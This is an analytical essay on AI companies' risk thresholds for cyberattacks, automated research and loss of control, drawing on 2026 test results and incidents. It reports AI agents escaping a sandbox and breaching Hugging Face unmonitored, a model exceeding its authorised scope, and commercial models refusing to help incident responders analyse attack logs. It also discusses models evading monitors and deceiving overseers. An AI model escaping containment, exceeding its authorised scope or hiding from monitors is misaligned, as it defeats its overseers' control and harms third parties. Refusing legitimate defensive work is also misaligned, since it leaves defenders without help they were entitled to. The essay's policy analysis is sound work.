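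AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated network built around the technology that runs industrial equipment. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

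Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. A true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent could plausibly produce 3 successes in 10. But a single success is enough to show that a model can do the task.

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than that trend predicted. These estimates are rough, partly because only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more.

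### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones has no defenders watching the network and no defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The attacker starts inside the network, whose builders deliberately left a path to the end. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but said it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

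A rough calculation shows how much defenders might reduce a model's success rate. Suppose the 32 steps are equally hard and independent. A model that completes the whole attack 60 percent of the time must succeed at each step about 98.4 percent of the time. If defenders had a 5 percent chance of catching and expelling it at each step, its overall success rate would fall to about 12 percent, and if they had a 10 percent chance, to about 2 percent.

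But an attacker can try many networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. At a similar price, a model that succeeded 2 percent of the time would cost roughly $4,000 per network taken over. A company with an alert security team could be fairly safe from any one attempt even as attacks on companies became much more common.

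AI agents have also attacked real targets. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the security company Sysdig had documented what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack. During a test the same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These attacks show that models can use this ability outside a simulation, but neither resembled the catastrophes for which companies set thresholds. So q, the probability that a model has the capability, is now close to 1 for the attack on a weakly defended network, but s, the probability that this capability leads to a catastrophe, is still a matter of judgement.

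### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to ARI, the company reported that the model had found, and in some cases exploited, zero-days in major software, including bugs that earlier reviewers had missed for decades. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, in which it works with dozens of organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and Cisco, to find and fix as many flaws as possible in widely used software before attackers get a similar model.

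Anthropic's chief science officer said these abilities didn't come from specialised training and that Mythos had improved in many other areas too. ARI infers that other companies making general improvements would probably reach similar abilities soon. It calls Anthropic's restraint responsible but voluntary, and sees little that would make the next developer do the same.

The head start over other companies was indeed short. AISI tested GPT-5.5 the same month and saw a comparable jump in ability. By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, according to CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre. But the testers switched off some of the safeguards that public users would face, so public release did not give everyone the abilities that these tests measured.

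Early access also has to lead to repairs. Rosen and Covino argue in *After Mythos*, a national security memo, that restricting a model gives defenders an advantage only if agencies share information well enough for people to fix flaws in time. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for faults in a test version of the institute's research platform, and found and fixed several real ones.

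### Tools that were already superhuman

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI's skill at finding software flaws calls for extraordinary restrictions. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that automated tools have been "superhuman" at this for years. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would lead a program into each part of its code. Anyone, including attackers, could download such tools for free, but defenders gained a great deal because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

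Narayanan and Kapoor also recall how people dealt with worms, programs that spread by themselves through the early internet and caused billions of dollars in damage. Software makers improved browsers and operating systems, tested their code automatically, distributed fixes more effectively and paid outsiders who reported flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this took time. Attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. They think government help with security could plausibly have reduced the harm.

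The comparison works well for finding flaws but less well for whole attacks. A fuzzer typically produces an input that crashes a program, and a skilled person still has to turn the crash into an exploit and use it against a target. Astra wrote the exploits too, and Mythos Preview worked its way through an entire simulated network. Past tools automated one stage of an attack while human expertise limited the rest, and the newer models may be removing that limit.

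Defenders' deeper access also mainly helps companies that write software. A hospital mostly runs software that others wrote, so it has to learn that a fix exists, check that the fix won't disrupt anything important and find someone to install it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies will be "at real risk". Many of these probably resemble the weakly defended networks that AISI thinks Mythos Preview could attack, and Cooling Tower somewhat resembles a utility. The argument from earlier tools is therefore weakest for the organisations about which AISI's results are most worrying.

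Narayanan and Kapoor propose making these organisations more resilient. They want hospitals and utilities to get help from AI in testing their own defences, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They also accept that restricting advanced models might help in the short run.

### How long a restriction lasts

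AISI's measurements mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a restriction gains a few months at most. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was the most capable open model for cyber tasks in AISI's comparison. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on short tasks testing particular skills, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on simulated networks. AISI therefore estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

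The next leading open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, has since completed The Last Ones once.

| Model | Weights | Released or announced | Average steps out of 32 | Full attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |

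Kimi K3 was about five months behind the closed models in the average number of steps completed. But an open model completed the whole attack little more than three months after Anthropic announced the first closed model to do so. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the tests.

Open models are further behind at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 ran code of its choice on the target in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The lag may be longer for the most dangerous abilities, which are the ones the Critical threshold covers.

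A few months can be valuable if people use them. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the organisations still exposed to a flaw install the fix every two months. After four months a quarter would still be exposed, and after seven months about 9 percent. For an organisation that never installs fixes, the lag only delays the exposure. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders.

### Models that refused to help a defender

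Restrictions can also hinder defenders. During the July attack, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then used GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own computers.

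Hugging Face didn't say at first which models had refused. Platformer's account mentions models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but Hugging Face's later technical report named only Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes Hugging Face as saying these models "refused a large part of that work".

Government pressure, as well as Anthropic's own thresholds, may explain some of Fable's caution. Platformer writes that the Trump administration made companies limit their models' cyber abilities as a condition of release. In June the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had found a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduced, just over a week before the attack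 began. Government pressure is a weaker explanation for Opus, which the notice doesn't list among the suspended models.

Critics of restrictions cited the case. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI czar, wrote that the safeguards "actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said defenders need open models because they can use them "without asking anyone’s permission". His business depends on open models, but others have had similar trouble. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, an issue of the AI newsletter The Batch, mentions that its writer's team had a similar experience.

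The refusals are clear evidence of R, the extra risk that safeguards create, though the harm here seems to have been small. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and it didn't claim that the refusals had made the damage worse. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But it had a substitute only because another company had released a capable model openly. If governments had managed to restrict open models as well, the same refusals could have done much more harm.

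Sacks's argument applies to analyzing logs, which a Chinese model did well, but not to writing advanced exploits, where the best American models can do things that Kimi K3 cannot. A company could reasonably let its models analyze the logs of an attack while still restricting help with new attacks.

### Vetted access

Supporters of restriction can reply that companies should verify defenders' identities and then give them fuller access. OpenAI has offered trusted access since GPT-5.3-Codex. For Astra, it planned to start with a small group of testers, then expand defensive use through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A model can't determine from a log whether the person submitting it is a defender, but the company can check beforehand. Hugging Face's security staff might not have needed GLM-5.2 if they had already had such access to a model that allowed this work.

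Organisations need to be vetted before an attack, because they will have little time to apply for access during one. Large companies with security teams can prepare for this, but a small hospital may not know that the programme exists, so vetted access could favour the organisations that are already best defended. Security firms that work for many small clients could reduce this problem if they had access.

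Some defenders will want an open model anyway. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so it didn't have to send stolen passwords and other sensitive data to another company. It advised defenders to choose and check an open model before they need one. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it intended in the long run and might interrupt legitimate defensive work.

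### Whether restriction was the right response

The trigger was well founded. Someone who thought in 2024 that AI would never carry out a complex cyberattack could have accepted the threshold as a harmless precaution, and tests would later have proved them wrong. This is how Karnofsky's neutrality argument is supposed to work. The precautionary rating in February 2026 also looks better justified than the biological ones do so far, since Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack only two months later. It remains unclear whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, because that threshold refers to reasonably well-protected targets and AISI's network was not reasonably well protected.

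The case for restriction depends on more than the trigger. Let H be the harm that a restriction prevents each month, T the number of months before attackers get a similar model elsewhere, and V the later harm that defenders prevent by using those months to fix flaws. Once the capability is certain, the restriction is worthwhile if

H × T + V > C + R,

where C is still the cost of the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about open models is that T is small. Project Glasswing is mainly an attempt to make V large, and it could be worthwhile even if T is only four months. V will be much smaller for hospitals that can't install the fixes, unless somebody pays to help them. Refusing to read an attacker's logs adds to R and probably does very little for H or V.

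Nobody has published a good estimate of H or V, so we can't tell whether withholding Mythos did more good than harm. The evidence does favour a short restriction on the most dangerous abilities, with early access for defenders, over broad refusals or an attempt to keep those abilities scarce for years. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that. They would still object if a government made the restriction permanent, or if it used the extra months from Anthropic's restriction as a reason to put off helping the hospitals.

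## Thresholds for automated AI research and loss of control

The thresholds for automated AI research and loss of control cover risks that, unlike those behind the biological and cyber thresholds, don't require a person who wants to do harm. AI might speed up its own development until people can't keep up, or a model might act against its developer's intentions and nobody would be able to stop it. Whether either could happen depends on how AI develops from here, which is what the two camps disagree about most. Catastrophic misalignment is also the one risk that Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative outright, so the objection should be strongest against these thresholds.

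### How the companies word the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or by several months in which an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

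Google also has two levels. At the lower one, people have used AI to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past. At the higher one, AI could replace any of the company's teams that work on making AI more capable, at roughly the same cost.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* treats automated research as one route to loss of control. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could significantly affect the world. The framework lists two outcomes to prevent: the company can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment, or it can no longer monitor the model in use.

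Google has a separate, lower-tier threshold, called Stealth and Situational Awareness, for models that might evade oversight. A model reaches it when it understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, has three tiers for loss of control. At the top tier, a model is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

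These thresholds imply three main threat models.

| Threat model | Thresholds based on it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Progress outruns oversight | OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement; Meta's outcome about evaluation | New abilities appear faster than the company can test for them |
| The wrong hands get an automated researcher | Google's two research levels | Someone steals the model and uses it to build far more powerful ones |
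| A model evades its overseers | Google's stealth level; Meta's outcome about monitoring; OpenAI's top tier for loss of control | The model hides what it is doing, or disables the systems that watch it |

### How much the wording assumes

Someone who doubts catastrophic risks has to concede fairly little to accept the thresholds based on the speed of research. A company can observe whether its research is going five times as fast as in 2024, and someone who expects AI to progress slowly can agree to such a threshold believing that research will never reach it. OpenAI's High level also requires only stronger security. The Critical level is much more demanding because it includes the same promise to halt development as the Critical level for cyberattacks.

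Thresholds for loss of control assume more. In the earlier formula for when safeguards are worthwhile, s was the probability that a capability leads to catastrophe if nobody adds safeguards. For a model that might escape control, s is roughly the product of three probabilities:

s = (the model acts against its developer's intentions) × (existing controls fail to stop it) × (a catastrophe follows).

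Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. Google leaves room for doubt about the first, since it can accept the risk from a model that has reached the stealth threshold if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. Reaching the threshold mainly triggers periodic risk assessments, with further safeguards only if an assessment finds the risk unacceptable.

Meta comes close to setting the third probability at 1. It doesn't try to list the catastrophes that might follow a loss of control, because it thinks many of them may not be foreseeable. In a footnote, it assumes that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize", because it thinks it unrealistic to expect a system nobody controls to always perform as intended. This may be sensible for planning, but it assumes the point in dispute, so the critics' charge fits Meta's threshold better than any other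 compared here.

The companies admit that this work is immature. Meta calls its threat modelling for loss of control "nascent". OpenAI describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. In 2025 it also turned two capabilities into research topics without capability thresholds of their own, because their threat models weren't mature enough. These were long-range autonomy and a model's ability to copy itself and survive.

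### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to hold

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a sufficiently capable AI will acquire power, so they try to make sure it uses that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stop capable AI from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. If they are right, a system that crosses a capability threshold is harmless until someone gives it access to money, infrastructure or weapons.

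Narayanan and Kapoor respond to a well-known thought experiment about an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes the command literally, seizes the world's resources and turns them into paperclips. They argue that nobody would give such a system control of anything important, because an organisation would first try it on something small, such as fetching paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this command too literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Any system would have to pass many such tests before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions.

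A deceptive AI could behave well in these tests and cause harm later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem", albeit an important one. Developers can examine the inside of a model, and better AI also helps them detect deception. If they miss it, defences outside the model, such as financial controls and secure infrastructure, can still help prevent harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to controls that engineers already use in other fields, such as stopping a system automatically when it passes a safety limit and giving each user or program only the access it needs.

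They think businesses will mostly adopt such controls for their own reasons, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. They want regulation to fill the gaps.

### Speed limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that faster AI research would change the world much more slowly than it changed AI. A new method affects society only after people have turned it into products and organisations have changed how they work to use them. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Where errors can do serious harm, developers can't improve the product quickly either. An AI can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because each new round of driving on real roads had to be safe.

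Research may have limits too. Hardware and money are scarce, and AI researchers have often crowded around popular ideas, as when they neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. They don't rule out recursive self-improvement, but they expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, with no single turning point.

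According to the essay, the argument about products and adoption holds even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan's July 2026 keynote, where he made an exception for recursive self-improvement. If the speed of research hardly affects AI's impact, it is unclear why he needs the exception. The later position seems more reasonable, but it brings Narayanan closer to the position of the companies, whose research thresholds are meant to detect much the same event.

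### The AI Futures Project's answers

The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters of AI, rather than the most careful ones, will determine how fast it spreads. For automated research, the adopters that matter are the AI companies themselves, which are lightly regulated and very good at using AI. Little prevents them from using their newest models immediately, and slow adoption by hospitals would not delay their automation of research.

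The AI Futures Project also questions whether real-world experience limits AI as strictly as Narayanan and Kapoor think. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. Self-driving cars took much longer partly because AI needs far more data than people do, and future AI may need less. The AI Futures Project agrees that progress will be gradual, in that it will have no sudden jumps, but points out that exponential growth is gradual in this sense too, so gradual progress could still be dangerously fast.

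These are good answers to the claim that research must stay slow, but they are less relevant to harm. A company could automate its research in a year and still need a long time to build robots or win the trust of hospitals. But the threat models based on fast research mostly don't depend on wide adoption. If new abilities appear faster than a company can test for them, the danger begins inside the company. Delays outside the company therefore mainly affect the third probability, that a catastrophe follows once control is lost, and they affect it only if the AI needs people's cooperation to do damage.

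The two sides agree about control in the near future. The AI Futures Project considers auditing and monitoring invaluable while AI is close to human ability, because they allow time to find better solutions. It doubts they will keep working once AI is much more capable, and compares the situation to espionage. Ordinary computer security works well against ordinary criminals, who have limited resources and no accomplices inside. An intelligence agency faces other states, so it has to worry that some employees are spies, however secure its computers are. Likewise, the AI Futures Project thinks developers will need to know whether a model is on their side.

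It also gives an example that counts against the idea that companies withdraw systems that misbehave. In 2025 an update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and produce violent abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The failure was early and public, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but it did the company little harm. A business has a strong reason to fix a failure only if customers leave or a regulator steps in.

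### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August 2026, but found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loops from AI into AI research were not yet self-sustaining.

A rough calculation shows that the first two findings are compatible. Suppose AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before. Research would then take 74 percent as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half of the work, and to reach the fivefold speed in OpenAI's Critical threshold, it would have to do 80 percent. The real speedup could differ, because leading a piece of work isn't the same as doing all of it, and AI might also carry out useful research that nobody would otherwise have had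 time for.

A similar sketch shows what "self-sustaining" means. Suppose each improvement in AI leads, through the research that the better AI does, to a further improvement k times as large. If k is 0.5, the total improvement is twice the original, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2. If k is 0.9, the total is ten times the original. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit unless something else, such as a shortage of computer chips, holds it back. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, in effect, that k is still below 1.

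The limits on research that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are reasons to think k will stay there, while the AI Futures Project expects it to rise as models improve. The 2026 evidence can't settle this, but it shows that researchers can measure some of what they disagree about. It is still consistent with full automation being far off, and it provides no evidence about whether automated research would be dangerous.

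### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a better test of the claim that misbehaving systems fail early and safely. OpenAI was testing a group of AI agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. The agents escaped and later broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) says they reportedly operated independently for days. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, the model it later rated Critical for cyberattacks, was not involved.

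After the intrusion, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the intrusion and early results for Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's monitoring, alignment and containment. OpenAI made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, although this needs roughly 20 percent more computing power. It also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

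Narayanan and Kapoor could read this as early failure followed by correction. The agents misbehaved in a test, before OpenAI had trusted them with anything important, and the result was an embarrassing break-in rather than a catastrophe. The company then shut the system down and redesigned it, much as the owners of the paperclip robot would. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the agents breached Hugging Face. A replay is an easier test than a live incident because the engineers already know what happened. Still, it suggests that the agents went unnoticed because OpenAI wasn't looking rather than because they were too clever to catch.

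The other reading is that unauthorised action reached a real company's systems before anyone at OpenAI noticed. The argument from early failure depends on having settings where a system can fail harmlessly. A robot sent to buy paperclips, for example, can do only limited damage. The sandbox was supposed to be such a setting, but the agents were capable enough to leave it and attack another company. The more capable a system is, the less its developers can rely on a test environment to keep its failures harmless.

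This second reading is more troubling for Narayanan and Kapoor, partly because they expect business incentives to lead companies to control their AI. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid breaking into another company, and it already knew how to monitor models, yet it left these agents unmonitored until after the incident. Axios reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real-world systems during evaluations.

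But the incident provides much less support for a threat model in which AI permanently escapes human control. Of the three probabilities that make up s, it raises the first two, since agents acted beyond what OpenAI had authorised and the controls failed to stop them. It provides little evidence about the third, because OpenAI kept the ability to stop the agents and change how it trains their successors.

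The intrusion also shows that the cyber and loss-of-control thresholds overlap. OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks already includes a concern about models that could both get past the company's own sandboxes and monitoring and operate independently for long periods. Fortune reports that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need safeguards against misalignment because the company thought the model hadn't shown such autonomy. Someone who accepts the cyber threshold but dismisses loss of control as speculative therefore still accepts part of the loss-of-control threat model.

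### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, presents the decision as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards.

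This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than the July intrusion does. The model failed in tests, and the company withheld it from customers. That decision made sense even if catastrophe was unlikely, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product. A bank or software company that thought loss of control was science fiction would still want the model held back.

However, OpenAI's standards in the autumn were partly a result of the intrusion in July. The company now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and it is hard to know whether it would have shelved the same model a year earlier. If a company changes its habits only after a serious incident, "early" correction may come before a catastrophe but after some harm to other people. That might be acceptable for most technologies. People who fear a loss of control object that the first such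 incident could be one from which nobody can recover, and we cannot tell from either case whether they are right.

Containment failed again soon after OpenAI introduced its new controls. On 20 September, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training got limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This time the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, so the company noticed the failure while it was happening, which is roughly the kind of progress an engineering problem should show.

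### Whether deception is only an engineering problem

None of these incidents tests the hardest case, a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being watched. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about deception depends on developers being able to find out what a model is really doing, and outsiders are starting to check. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers.

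Apollo will assess four claims: training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. If the claims hold up, they would be good evidence for the normal-technology view of today's models. If the last claim failed, developers could no longer treat a model's clean record as strong evidence of its intentions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

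OpenAI also wants companies to argue that training is safe before they continue it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation for every frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Narayanan and Kapoor single out reinforcement learning towards one goal over a long period as especially likely to produce misalignment, though they expect the resulting agents to be more ineffective than dangerous. The critics' own analysis therefore gives OpenAI's precaution some basis, but the proposal, like precautionary activation, puts the burden of proof on the developer, which evidence-first critics oppose.

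### A threshold for monitoring

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests basing common benchmarks partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems.

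A threshold for monitoring requires fewer assumptions than one for stealth or automated research. Narayanan and Kapoor list monitoring among their preferred means of control, and after July it is hard to argue that companies will always monitor their models unprompted. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a test of whether monitoring works without believing that any model would try to escape.

The rest of the proposal is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to accept. OpenAI justifies the limits by warning that a system far beyond human understanding could be difficult to control even if its designers meant it to follow human intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, and they doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI's help. So they could agree that a developer should know whether its monitoring works, and still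 reject a rule that stops the whole industry from building a more capable model when the monitoring doesn't work.

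## Which risks the companies chose to track

An if-then commitment can cover almost any risk a developer can test for. For example, a company could promise that if a model rates identical job applications differently according to the applicant's apparent race, it won't sell the model for hiring until it has fixed the problem. That commitment has a trigger, a test and a safeguard, and addresses a harm researchers have already documented. Most of the companies chose to track catastrophic risks instead, so the charge that thresholds entrench the developers' view of risk depends on how the companies made that choice.

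### Five companies' lists

According to METR, the most common threat models in the companies' policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The table compares five companies' lists. Anthropic's row comes from METR's December 2025 comparison, so it describes the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The other rows come from the companies' own frameworks.

| Company | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated research and loss of control | Manipulation | Everyday harms |
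|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | Yes | Self-improvement | Removed in 2025 | No |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Automated research | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Both | Exploratory threshold | No |
| Meta | Chemical and biological | Yes, including mass fraud | Both | No | No |
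| Cohere | No | Malware and insecure code | No | No | Discrimination, child abuse material |

The first four lists differ slightly from one another, and the chipmaker NVIDIA's differs from them all. According to METR, NVIDIA lists large-scale unlawful discrimination beside weapons and cyberattacks, so a company can put an everyday harm on the same list as a catastrophe. NVIDIA's policy also includes conditions for halting development, although METR doesn't count it among the nine policies with capability thresholds.

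### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it chooses which risks to track. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, it tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria.

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
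3. Severe: a plausible threat model leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody can currently bring about the outcome "as described (including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost)".
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

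None of the criteria requires the harm to be likely. For a risk to count as "plausible", there must be a way it could lead to disaster, but OpenAI doesn't have to estimate how often that would happen.

OpenAI's "net new" criterion resembles the critics' idea of marginal risk but is easier to satisfy. It compares the outcome with what people could do using existing tools, and gives tools available in 2021 as an example. A rival's AI model therefore doesn't count as an existing tool, even if anyone can download it. This avoids the problem with Reflection's trial, in which each new model might add little to the last one while the total danger grew. But an old crime also counts as new if AI makes it cheaper or lets less skilled people commit it, so the criterion probably rules out very little.

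The criteria also don't sort risks by how speculative they are. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list to a list of research topics, partly because it can't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear war as their example of a catastrophe that is not speculative. OpenAI also gave AI self-improvement its own category, arguing that a rapid acceleration could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". It is difficult to see how OpenAI can identify a causal path to consequences it finds hard to predict. Perhaps it applied the first criterion more loosely here because it can measure the speed of its own research.

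The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, approves the threat models, with advice from outside specialists and government where OpenAI considers it appropriate. OpenAI credits Meta's framework in a footnote as an influence on its criteria, and three of the four criteria in Meta's current version match OpenAI's almost word for word. This gives some support to the charge of entrenchment, since one company's view of which risks are worth tracking has helped shape another's.

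The list may change again. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of it dates to 2023. But in September, OpenAI still used the 2025 version to rate Astra.

### How persuasion came off the list

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework, along with cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. It removed persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI said that persuasion risks didn't fit its criteria for tracking, and that many of them required solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would instead rely on banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating influence operations, and supporting standards and state laws that help people trace where AI-generated content came from.

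OpenAI doesn't specify which criterion persuasion fails. Persuasion probably meets the "net new" criterion, because an AI that argues individually with a million voters does something no campaign could afford in 2021. Researchers can also measure persuasion, although a persuasion score may not closely track any severe harm. Persuasion more likely fails on severity and the fifth criterion. A manipulated election would be a serious harm, but it wouldn't by itself kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and voters could correct the mistake at the next election. But mass persuasion might be unusually hard to remedy, because the people who would have to reverse it might be the ones who had been persuaded.

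Fortune (2025) reported that some specialists praised the revised framework's clearer categories and greater attention to emerging threats, such as AI that copies itself, while others were concerned.

OpenAI's argument about society-wide solutions resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, but OpenAI applies it selectively. It still tracks biological weapons and cyberattacks, even though these risks also have society-wide solutions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals install software fixes.

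Google, by contrast, tracks much the same risk. It has a threshold for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale as a result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. It argues against very costly security for such models because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. Even so, it recommends the same security level as for its weapons and cyber thresholds.

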